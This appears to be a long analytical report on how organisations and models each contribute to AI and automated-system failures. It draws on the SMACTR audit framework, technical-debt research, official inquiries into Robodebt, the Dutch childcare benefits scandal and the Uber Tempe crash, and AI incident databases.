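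When staff and a manual disagree, the staff will not always be right. Experienced people also pick up bad habits, and they may skip a safety step that the manual includes. The person responsible for the quality of the advice should decide which source to follow and record why.

The story comes from retrospective diaries by two engineers who helped design and build the chatbot. They drew on evaluation logs and deployment records and checked each other's entries, then a third researcher and an outside expert reviewed the entries. Suksakul and colleagues also interviewed eight AI experts from universities and industry, recruited through their own networks, all with at least three years' experience. They labelled passages from the diaries and interviews with about 2,300 short codes. They merged overlapping codes over four rounds, then grouped the remaining codes into four themes in a fifth. The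 abstract reports 1,435 codes, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The theme of **AI governance and human authority** matters most for assigning decisions. People negotiated authority during the work, depending on who had the expertise and how much they trusted the outputs, and often went beyond their formal roles. **Iterative refinement** covers how teams repeatedly tried a design, compared its scores with expert judgement and revised it when the two conflicted. **Lifecycle and operational constraints** covers the staff shortages, computing budgets and deadlines that led teams to narrow a project or postpone improvements. **Collaboration and coordination** covers how people with different jobs agreed on what to measure and learned what the system could do.

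The finding about authority means that any table of responsibilities can be wrong about who decides. A company can formally assign a decision to the head of support while an engineer makes it in practice. The record should therefore name the person who actually decided.

The study covers one firm and eight interviews, relies on people's accounts of their own work and has no comparison group. The rebuild changed the software and the source of its knowledge together, so nobody can tell which change helped. The paper names its accuracy measures but gives no scores for either version. The diaries end with an internal trial and preparations for deployment, so they cannot show how well oversight works after years of use. Suksakul and colleagues call the themes "validated" in the conclusion but preliminary in the introduction, which is fairer. They have yet to turn the themes into a framework, which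 they plan to test on a chatbot for business analysis.

### Choosing data and acceptable errors

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners who build software on models that others have trained, surveyed 86 and compared developers' concerns with 874 reported incidents. Developers were generally aware of what could go wrong, but they often took inadequate precautions when preparing a project and selecting a model, and they complained of too little concrete guidance. If a team picks a popular model without recording what it needs the model to do, it will struggle to say later whether the model was defective or just wrong for the job.

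Bad data can also result from a decision that left out the people who understood the work. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The developers treated experts such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, they blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or non-compliant. Some experts may have been careless, but a farmer who has no say in the categories cannot easily tell anyone that one makes no sense, and the error will end up in the dataset.

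Experts may need preparation before they can share this authority. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) follows a team that asked experts to help write evaluation criteria for a teaching chatbot. A second language model would use these criteria to judge the chatbot. The experts began to fully understand the second model's role only when they saw sample scores with explanations. Developers can also learn from experts' work environment. *'Drop your ML tools'* (2025), a 25-month study of a plant-breeding company, found that working with the experts' own tools changed how developers approached the system.

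### Approving the launch

Suppose the insurer's model wrongly rejects 2% of claims in its final test. Without an agreed threshold, nobody can say whether it has passed, and the people who want to launch will probably decide that it has. When customers complain, people will call the model inaccurate, even though its error rate hasn't changed since the test.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, proposed an internal audit that would run alongside development and finish before launch. The audit borrows methods from aerospace, medicine and finance. It is called SMACTR after its five stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection.

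One example is an audit of an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During scoping, the auditors ask what the booth is for and whom it could harm. During mapping, they find out who is building it, interview them and start a list of possible failures. For example, the booth might not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common.

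The auditors then collect the documents, including a datasheet on where the data came from and a model card on the model's intended use and how well it performs for different groups. In the testing stage, they try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan with the engineers. The company might retrain the model on more varied faces, or leave the automatic trigger off until a customer turns it on. For a second imaginary product, which screens families for child abuse, the company might abandon the project.

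All the records go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions. An investigator can then tell whether the team chose to accept an error rate or never discussed it.

The framework leaves open the hardest decision, which is where to set the threshold for acceptable performance. Raji and colleagues note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and suggest that something similar could be developed for ethics. Their auditors can inform a decision to abandon a product, but a company's leaders may ignore them. The paper also acknowledges that the auditors share an interest with the company that employs them. Its examples use an invented company and two invented products, so they show how an audit would run but not that it prevents harm.

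Researchers still use SMACTR as a reference point. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines a social network from outside with only part of its code, notes that SMACTR assumes the organisation will give auditors access to its engineers and internal documents. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the public and other outsiders do not see internal audits as credible or independent.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found internal audit "almost entirely absent" from the leading AI developers' published safety frameworks. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework falls under the company's general internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, so a company could do more or less than it has promised.

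Launch can be split into several decisions. In a guide from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2024), hospitals begin with a silent evaluation, in which the system processes current cases but nobody acts on its outputs. They then run a small pilot before wider use. At each step, someone can stop the rollout before it affects more patients, provided they know what result would justify stopping.

The launch decision also has to specify who the system is for. In *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation*, the American Medical Association (AMA) gives the example of a team that forgot to restrict a tool's output to adult patients. A speaker describes the danger of changing a patient's care as a result. To a doctor treating a child, the output would look like a bad prediction, even though the model might be sound for adults.

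### Watching for drift

After launch, the people who built a system and the people who use it can easily both fail to take responsibility for it. The decisions that the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) lists for a health-care rollout therefore include what to monitor and who is accountable when something goes wrong. If nobody is responsible for monitoring, the system's performance can decline slowly and unnoticed until it causes a scandal, and then the decline looks like a sudden failure of the model.

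*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), the best-known account of why live systems need this attention, argues that machine learning is quick to deploy but expensive to maintain. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Sculley and colleagues, all at Google, said that machine learning adds debts that programmers cannot find by reading the code, because the system's behaviour also depends on data.

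They call the central difficulty "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines its inputs, so changing one can alter how much weight the others carry. Suppose another department supplies the insurer with repair costs that are always 10% too low, and the model learns to compensate. If that department then corrects the figures without telling anyone, the unchanged model will overestimate the cost of every repair, even though its data have improved.

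Sculley and colleagues suggest three things to monitor:

- **The balance of predictions.** If the model predicts that 15% of claims are invalid, about 15% should turn out to be. This catches many problems, but a useless model that always predicted the average would pass.
- **The number of actions.** If the insurer normally rejects 100 claims a day, a limit of 200 could trigger an alert and an investigation.
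- **The supply of data.** The teams that provide data should test it and pass on warnings when something breaks.

They also warn that relying on people to answer alerts can fail when time is short, and often prefer an automatic response. A person then decides earlier, by setting the limit and choosing what the software will do when it reaches that limit.

The 2015 paper argued from experience and acknowledged that technical debt has no strict measure. Later researchers have tried to measure it by counting code comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 477 software projects, a third of which used large language models (LLMs). The LLM projects typically went 492 days before the first such comment, compared with 204 for older machine-learning projects, but then accumulated them quickly.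 Deployment and monitoring accounted for 30% of the classified debt in LLM projects, the largest share of any stage. Developers removed about half of all such comments, but only 4.2% of those that were the first in their file.

This method misses every shortcut that nobody admitted. It also produces false alarms, which made up 44% of the 377 flagged comments that the researchers checked. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents by working out how 31 known kinds of debt might appear in them. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how common these problems are.

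### Changing a live system

An update can invalidate decisions that people made about the previous version. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a manually set threshold. Suppose the insurer rejects any claim that scores above 0.8, which applies to 3,000 of its 20,000 monthly claims. A new version ranks the claims just as well but gives slightly higher scores, so 4,000 now exceed 0.8. The insurer then rejects 1,000 more claims a month, although nobody decided that it should. Customers would say that the new model is too harsh, but the engineers could fix this by raising the threshold, without changing the model. The head of claims should approve the new threshold, because it determines how many people have their claims rejected.

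Updates can also make the overseers' training obsolete. Take the insurer after it has improved its review process, when only 161 of 400 wrong rejections a month go uncorrected. Suppose reviewers do this well because they have learned that the model is bad at storm claims. Engineers then release an update that handles storms properly and cuts wrong rejections to 300, most of them now about burst pipes. The reviewers go on concentrating on storms, and their detection rate halves to 35%, while 90% of errors still reach them and managers still reverse 95% of those they detect:

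300 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.35 × 0.95) ≈ 210

The model makes a quarter fewer mistakes, but about 50 more customers a month lose money they are owed. This result depends on how good review was before the update. With the insurer's original, weaker review, the same update would have reduced uncorrected errors from 340 to about 278, even if detection had halved. An organisation with good review has more to lose from an update that nobody explains to its reviewers. It could hold back the release until reviewers have practised on the new version's mistakes, and record the date they did so.

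### Switching it off

An organisation needs a criterion for retiring an AI system, and people can set one more honestly before they grow attached to the system. The broadband company might decide to withdraw its chatbot if staff have to correct more than 10% of sampled answers for two months running. CHAI's guide includes an audit after wider deployment to decide whether to maintain, refine or "sunset" the system. Without a criterion or a review date, a chatbot can keep giving advice about routers the company no longer sells, and customers will blame the AI.

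Whoever retires a system also has to find out what depends on it. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. If the insurer's marketing department uses claim scores to decide who gets discount offers, switching off the claims model will disrupt those offers.

Leaving old parts in place can be worse. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code that nobody had removed.

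A company also needs people who can do the work once the system is switched off. Weave's allocators used to draw on their experience to override poor forecasts, and the company now employs about half as many. If its forecasting tool began to fail, Weave could switch it off in an afternoon but might need months to hire and train people to do the tool's work.

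## What did official inquiries into failed systems find?

Researchers who study a company like Weave see only what the company agrees to show them. Official inquiries can often make people hand over documents and answer questions, so they have a better chance of finding out who knew about a problem and who could have acted on it. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), for example, issued 380 formal notices demanding information or documents, received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses.

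### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was the popular name for a government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared while on benefits with the earnings employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the department sent the person a letter telling them to go online and explain. If the person did not reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt from the result.

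Robodebt used a fixed rule that a clerk could have applied with a calculator. It involved no machine learning and was not AI.

The rule was wrong because benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an average does not show. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits. Her employer reports A$13,000 and gives the whole year as the period, so the software spreads the money over 26 fortnights at A$500 each. Suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight. (All these figures are invented.) The software would conclude that the department had overpaid her by:

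13 × 0.5 × (500 − 300) = A$1,300

She owes nothing, but the department would demand A$1,430 if it added the 10% penalty. A better formula would not have prevented this, because an annual total does not show how much someone earned each fortnight.

The software also had ordinary faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some jobs twice when it failed to match an employer's name. The department launched it nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens with users.

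Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the figures only started an investigation. Each year compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. They contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to supply detailed pay information. Robodebt removed this work from most cases and left people to prove that they owed nothing. The government planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken the officers about 43 years at their old pace. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and the department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters.

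People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would calculate most debts from averages. By late January 2017 it had done so for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

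Many people saw the problem in time to limit the damage. The Commission traced what happened to their warnings:

| When | The warning | The response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, doubted that averaging fitted the law | A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned the need for new legislation |
| March 2015 | Officials had that briefing when they drafted the proposal for Cabinet | The proposal left out averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary |
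| Early 2017 | Journalists and welfare groups described wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those individual cases and ignored the wider point |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
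| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General gave similar advice | The government stopped relying on averages alone that November |

The lawyers, tribunal members and welfare groups knew enough to object, so the simplest socio-technical explanation, that nobody did, does not fit this record. But none of them could stop the scheme. Ministers and department heads had the authority to stop it, but some warnings never reached them in a clear form, and those that did conflicted with a budget that counted on A$1.7 billion in savings over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

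The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The Commission's 57 recommendations included a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules behind them, and a body with the power to audit them. It also wanted managers to respond to feedback from frontline staff, and departments to finalise draft legal advice within three months of receiving it or record why they had not.

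The counterfactual test changes the technology and the organisation separately. Repairing the software faults would have left the main problem in place, but requiring real evidence of fortnightly earnings before raising a debt, which was a policy and staffing decision, would have removed it. Putting a person back into the process would not have been enough, although Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". In the manual version of the scheme that the department ran in 2015, staff still relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when someone did not respond. The compliance officers of earlier years had protected people because their job was to collect evidence before anyone demanded money. At 20,000 files a year, they could not have delivered the savings, so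 the realistic alternative was a much smaller scheme.

As Sun also notes, Robodebt was not technically AI, so it cannot show how often trained models make mistakes or whether people can spot them. It is good evidence of how a large organisation treats warnings about an automated system. The flaw was simple enough for a lawyer to explain in a page, yet the scheme ran for four years. A flaw inside a complex model would be harder to explain and easier to deny, so there is little reason to expect a department to respond faster to one.

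### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a risk model. About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit when the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated. A branch of the Tax Administration paid the benefit, checked for fraud and recovered overpayments. One of the branch's systems automatically marked certain applications as risky. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes this system as a self-learning algorithm that the tax office introduced in 2013.

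The AP's English statement, *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, explains that the system treated applicants' nationality (Dutch or non-Dutch) as an indicator of risk. The tax office did not need this information to judge risk, and using it was illegal. The office also kept records of dual nationality that should have played no part in assessing claims. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AP found that the tax office should have deleted such data in 2014 but still held it for 1.4 million people four years later.

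The AP was judging whether the tax office had broken the law, not whether the model predicted fraud accurately. A model can be fairly accurate and still discriminate. If inspectors have spent years checking foreign parents more closely, a model trained on their files will direct them to the same families. It will also look accurate when tested against those files, just as an insurer's model that copies its assessors' mistakes looks accurate when tested against their decisions.

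The tax office gave an official the task of reviewing the applications that the system flagged. Amnesty reports that the official received no explanation of why an application had scored high. A reviewer in that position can look for errors in a family's paperwork but cannot question the score or discover that nationality contributed to it.

Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports that between 2004 and 2019 thousands of families lost their benefits and had to repay what they had received, sometimes because of something as minor as a missing signature. The authorities refused to restructure some families' debts, and people sold their homes and possessions. The courts offered limited protection, and the Dutch data protection authority (AP) criticised even the Council of State, the highest administrative court, for failing to notice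 the disproportionate effect on people with dual nationality.

A parliamentary commission concluded that the families had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government promised each victim €30,000. By December 2021, about 15,000 people had received the money, while thousands more were waiting for officials to assess their cases.

The counterfactual test has a mixed result here because there were two harms. Removing nationality from the model would have reduced discrimination in who came under suspicion, though other details that correlate with nationality might have preserved some of it. But a family that the improved model selected could still have lost everything over a missing signature. Making repayments proportionate to the mistake would have protected families from ruin but left the unfair selection in place. If the tax office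 introduced the model in 2013, it cannot have caused families to lose their benefits in the nine years before that. A parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms played a key part in the scandal, but the harsh recovery of benefits began before this model.

The inquiries did not end the practice. In its annual report for 2023, the AP warned that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used ill-considered algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

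In July 2025 the AP wrote to the state secretary responsible for the tax office about another risk model, RAM, and similar systems. The letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'* (2025), notes that the state secretary had already accepted, after a review by the accountants KPMG, that the office's use of RAM had not met the privacy and security rules of the time. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom, in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), reports that the AP found half of the tax office's algorithms to be unsubstantiated and discriminatory. The tax office thinks this overstates the finding, since the AP wrote only that it "questions" whether the algorithms comply with the law. Either way, the regulator was still finding similar problems more than four years after the cabinet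 fell.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 45 mph. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

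The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed what it did instead:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, later alternating with unknown object | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
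| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path: an emergency, but no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Gentle slowing and an audible alert |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling with the traffic. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

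Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent a collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber was relying on the operator in these moments, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began.

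The car had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one of two conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

These were serious technical defects, and Uber had good reason to expect at least one of them to cause trouble. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's training included practice with such pedestrians, but its software could not predict this hazard.

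Uber had also made the operators' job harder. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a simpler tablet for taking notes, so it could put more cars on the road. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. The company had no safety division, and the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also the safety manager.

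On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including 26.5 seconds continuously on an earlier pass of the same stretch of road. She looked up about one second before the impact. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand and had won a reward for her performance the previous quarter. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever checked her videos.

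Uber knew before the crash that some operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators doing so, usually because someone had reported a possible violation. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. An investigator can therefore criticise the lack of routine checks without relying on hindsight.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and a failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's oversight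 of vehicle testing was weak. The state had not required Uber to apply for permission to test its cars.

The counterfactual test supports both diagnoses, because several different changes would probably have saved the woman's life:

- **The operator.** An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and the NTSB concluded that this was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.
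- **Uber's software.** Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.
- **Volvo's braking.** The simulations suggest that leaving it on would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

Uber ran the software simulation itself, after its engineers knew exactly what had gone wrong, so the simulation is weak evidence that they could have written that version before the crash in March 2018. Volvo also had an interest in its own result, although a British research centre, Thatcham Research, obtained similar results with a dummy on a test track. Volvo's braking was already in the car, but Uber needed to do engineering work to make it operate alongside its own software, and had done so by December 2018, nine months after the crash.

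Bringing back the second operator would have been the easiest change, as Uber had employed one until about five months earlier, but it might not have prevented the crash. The second operator used to spend much of the time on a laptop and might not have seen the pedestrian either. However, the NTSB thought a colleague would also have reminded the driver of her duties, and a driver seems very unlikely to stream a show for a whole trip with a co-worker in the next seat.

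### The moral crumple zone

Legal responsibility for the death fell on the operator. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, despite having only limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest operator.

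The Tempe operator fits this description only in part. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, several seconds and a clear view, so she had more control than the Dutch official who received an unexplained risk score. She also broke a rule she knew about. But Uber had asked her to monitor automation, and the NTSB reviewed decades of research and found consistent evidence that people are very poor at this and get worse as failures become rarer. A company that relies on a bored person to catch a rare failure should expect some operators to stop watching, even if it cannot know which ones. The court case settled only the question of her guilt, which is separate from Uber's.

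The order in which an inquiry lists causes can encourage this transfer of blame. By law the NTSB does not assign fault, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a civil claim for damages. Even so, the NTSB names the operator in its "probable cause" and lists Uber's failings as contributing factors. The counterfactual evidence does not require that order. A newspaper that quoted only the first sentence would leave readers thinking that one operator using a phone had caused the crash.

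Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, used the official reports on the crash to identify 24 sources of risk in five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The epistemic group concerns what people knew and failed to know, which a search for technical faults can easily miss. The analysis is a useful corrective to explanations that focus on the distracted operator. However, it relies on the investigators' own evidence, so it cannot independently confirm their findings. It also doesn't establish which of the 24 risks made a difference that night, which would require testing whether the crash would still have happened without each one.

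### What inquiries miss

These three cases cannot show how common organisational failures are, because governments usually set up royal commissions and parliamentary inquiries when people already suspect that officials behaved badly. They do not hold inquiries when engineers fix a bug within a week or an overseer stops a dangerous system in time. Less visible failures can also escape official inquiry. Academic research, for example, brought public attention to Epic's sepsis model, a hospital tool that missed many of the patients it was meant to find. A collection of inquiries will therefore overrepresent management failures relative to ordinary model defects.

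An inquiry's job also affects what it finds. The AP enforces privacy law and found breaches of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had to explain how a government scheme went so wrong, and most of its recommendations concern how departments behave. Neither had the task of comparing a better model with better oversight. The NTSB came closest to doing so, because accident investigators look for ways to prevent future crashes, and they had the car's data for every fraction of a second. Government departments keep no comparable record, and the Royal Commission explained that it had to quote emails and briefs at length because direct evidence of what happened was so lacking.

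Agencies can mislead even an inquiry with legal powers. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, examined Robodebt while it was still running. Officials first withheld 2014 legal advice that had questioned income averaging and gave the Ombudsman a new opinion that supported it. When pressed, they handed over the old advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman then reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers cited this for years as proof that the scheme was sound, which helped to prolong the harm. In the Netherlands, Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the data protection authority, complained that the tax office had misled investigators several times.

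Inquiries into the same events can also reach different verdicts on the people involved. The Robodebt Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions in March 2026. Its investigation, *Operation Myrtleford*, found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigation cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the scheme's development and later became prime minister. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the investigators attributed his failure to spot misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was judging whether people had been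 corrupt, which is a separate question from whether they had done their jobs badly.

Compelling testimony can also make prosecution harder. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because key admissions they made during the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

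## How often is the organisation at fault, and how often the model?

Investigators examined Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and the Tempe crash because the failures were serious and public. To find out how often organisations cause AI failures, a researcher would need a list of failures that weren't chosen for being dramatic, with a reliable cause recorded for each. Several long lists exist, but reliable information about causes is much harder to find.

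### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, the best-known list of its kind, collects alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. Its founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from the shared accident records that helped make flying safer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database logged 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Until 2022 the yearly total stayed below 100.

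Nobody can tell from a 55% increase in incidents in a year whether AI systems became more dangerous, because nobody counts how many times people use AI. If use doubled over that year, the number of incidents per use fell by about 22%.

The total also depends on who collects the incidents. Human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database, which improves the records but favours English-language news and conspicuous events. The OECD's monitor automatically searches news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database logged in all of 2025.

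Surveys of companies have a different bias, because a company can report only the incidents it notices. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. If nobody monitors a system, its failures may never appear in such a survey, so the organisations with the worst oversight could report the fewest incidents.

Many incidents also involve neither a faulty model nor a careless deployer. Stanford HAI describes fraudsters who used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans they were in a relationship with him. Other criminals set up fake online shops after the retailer Joann Fabrics went bankrupt. In both cases the AI tools seem to have done what the criminals wanted. No overseer in a bank or hospital could have stopped them, although the companies that supplied the tools might have made the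 fraud harder.

### Looking for causes in news reports

Each entry in the AI Incident Database is a collection of media reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, which had 4,743 reports between them, though some had only one. A journalist who hears about a wrongly rejected insurance claim can rarely find out who approved the system's launch, how long reviewers had for each file, or whether managers let them reverse a decision. The Tempe crash is unusual because accident investigators published their evidence, which allowed Macrae to list 24 sources of risk.

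Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged public responses from the developers and deployers involved, partly in the hope of learning what went wrong. Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8% of new incidents had such a response. This figure overstates how often developers and deployers explain an incident, because a response only has to acknowledge the incident to count.

A short calculation shows how little can follow from so few responses. Let k be the share of incidents with a response, and suppose that every response does reveal the cause. Let p be the share of those incidents in which the organisation was at fault. If it was at fault in none of the remaining incidents, its share of the total is k·p. If it was at fault in all of them, its share is k·p + (1 − k). With k = 0.058 and an invented p of 0.8, the limits are:

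0.058 × 0.8 ≈ 5%

0.058 × 0.8 + 0.942 ≈ 99%

Companies that stay silent may differ from those that respond, so assuming they are similar is a doubtful way to narrow this range. Richards and colleagues report that many incidents at major technology companies that had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses, so the silence is not random.

Experts can also try to infer causes from the reports. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a coding scheme for this called Goals, Methods, and Failures. Coders record what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault probably caused the incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives drift and insufficient training data as examples of such faults. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that outsiders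 seldom know the exact cause, so coders mark each label as known or potential.

The scheme records only technical causes. If an insurer's reviewer spots a wrong rejection but has no power to reverse it, the coder can record the bad storm data but not the reviewer's lack of authority. Someone who counted the labels would therefore conclude that AI failures are always technical.

MIT runs a tracker that uses large language models to sort the same incidents in other ways. One of its schemes classifies them by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. This comes closer to separating organisational faults from model faults, but the language model must choose a single category each time. It therefore can't record both causes when an AI system makes a wrong rejection and a hurried reviewer lets it through.

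Experts can disagree about an incident even when they read the same articles. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under EU law, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. MIT suggests that incomplete reports are one reason. The sample is tiny, and judging severity is different from judging cause. But if reviewers cannot tell from an article how badly someone was hurt, they will probably also struggle to tell whose decision led to the harm.

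### The studies that come closest

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) come closest to counting the causes of AI failures. They examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and found that problems with how people used the system caused most of them. The incidents usually harmed people other than the user. This result lends support to the socio-technical diagnosis because it suggests that looking only for faults in the model would miss most of what went wrong.

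However, a use-related failure is not necessarily a failure of oversight. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), which builds on the same research, includes a scenario about undisclosed or unwelcome use. That could describe a manager who hides the use of a chatbot from customers, or a stranger who makes a fake video of a neighbour. Better workplace oversight might have stopped the manager, but not the stranger.

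*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and assigns each a single primary failure, the one that contributed "most proximally". The resulting shares add up to 100% only because this method leaves out every other cause. Under such a rule, a coder could attribute the Tempe crash to the operator's phone use and omit Uber's software and managers. The best place to prevent the harm also differs across the study's detailed cases. It was what the model would generate in one, the design of the interaction in another, and the institution that deployed the system in the last.

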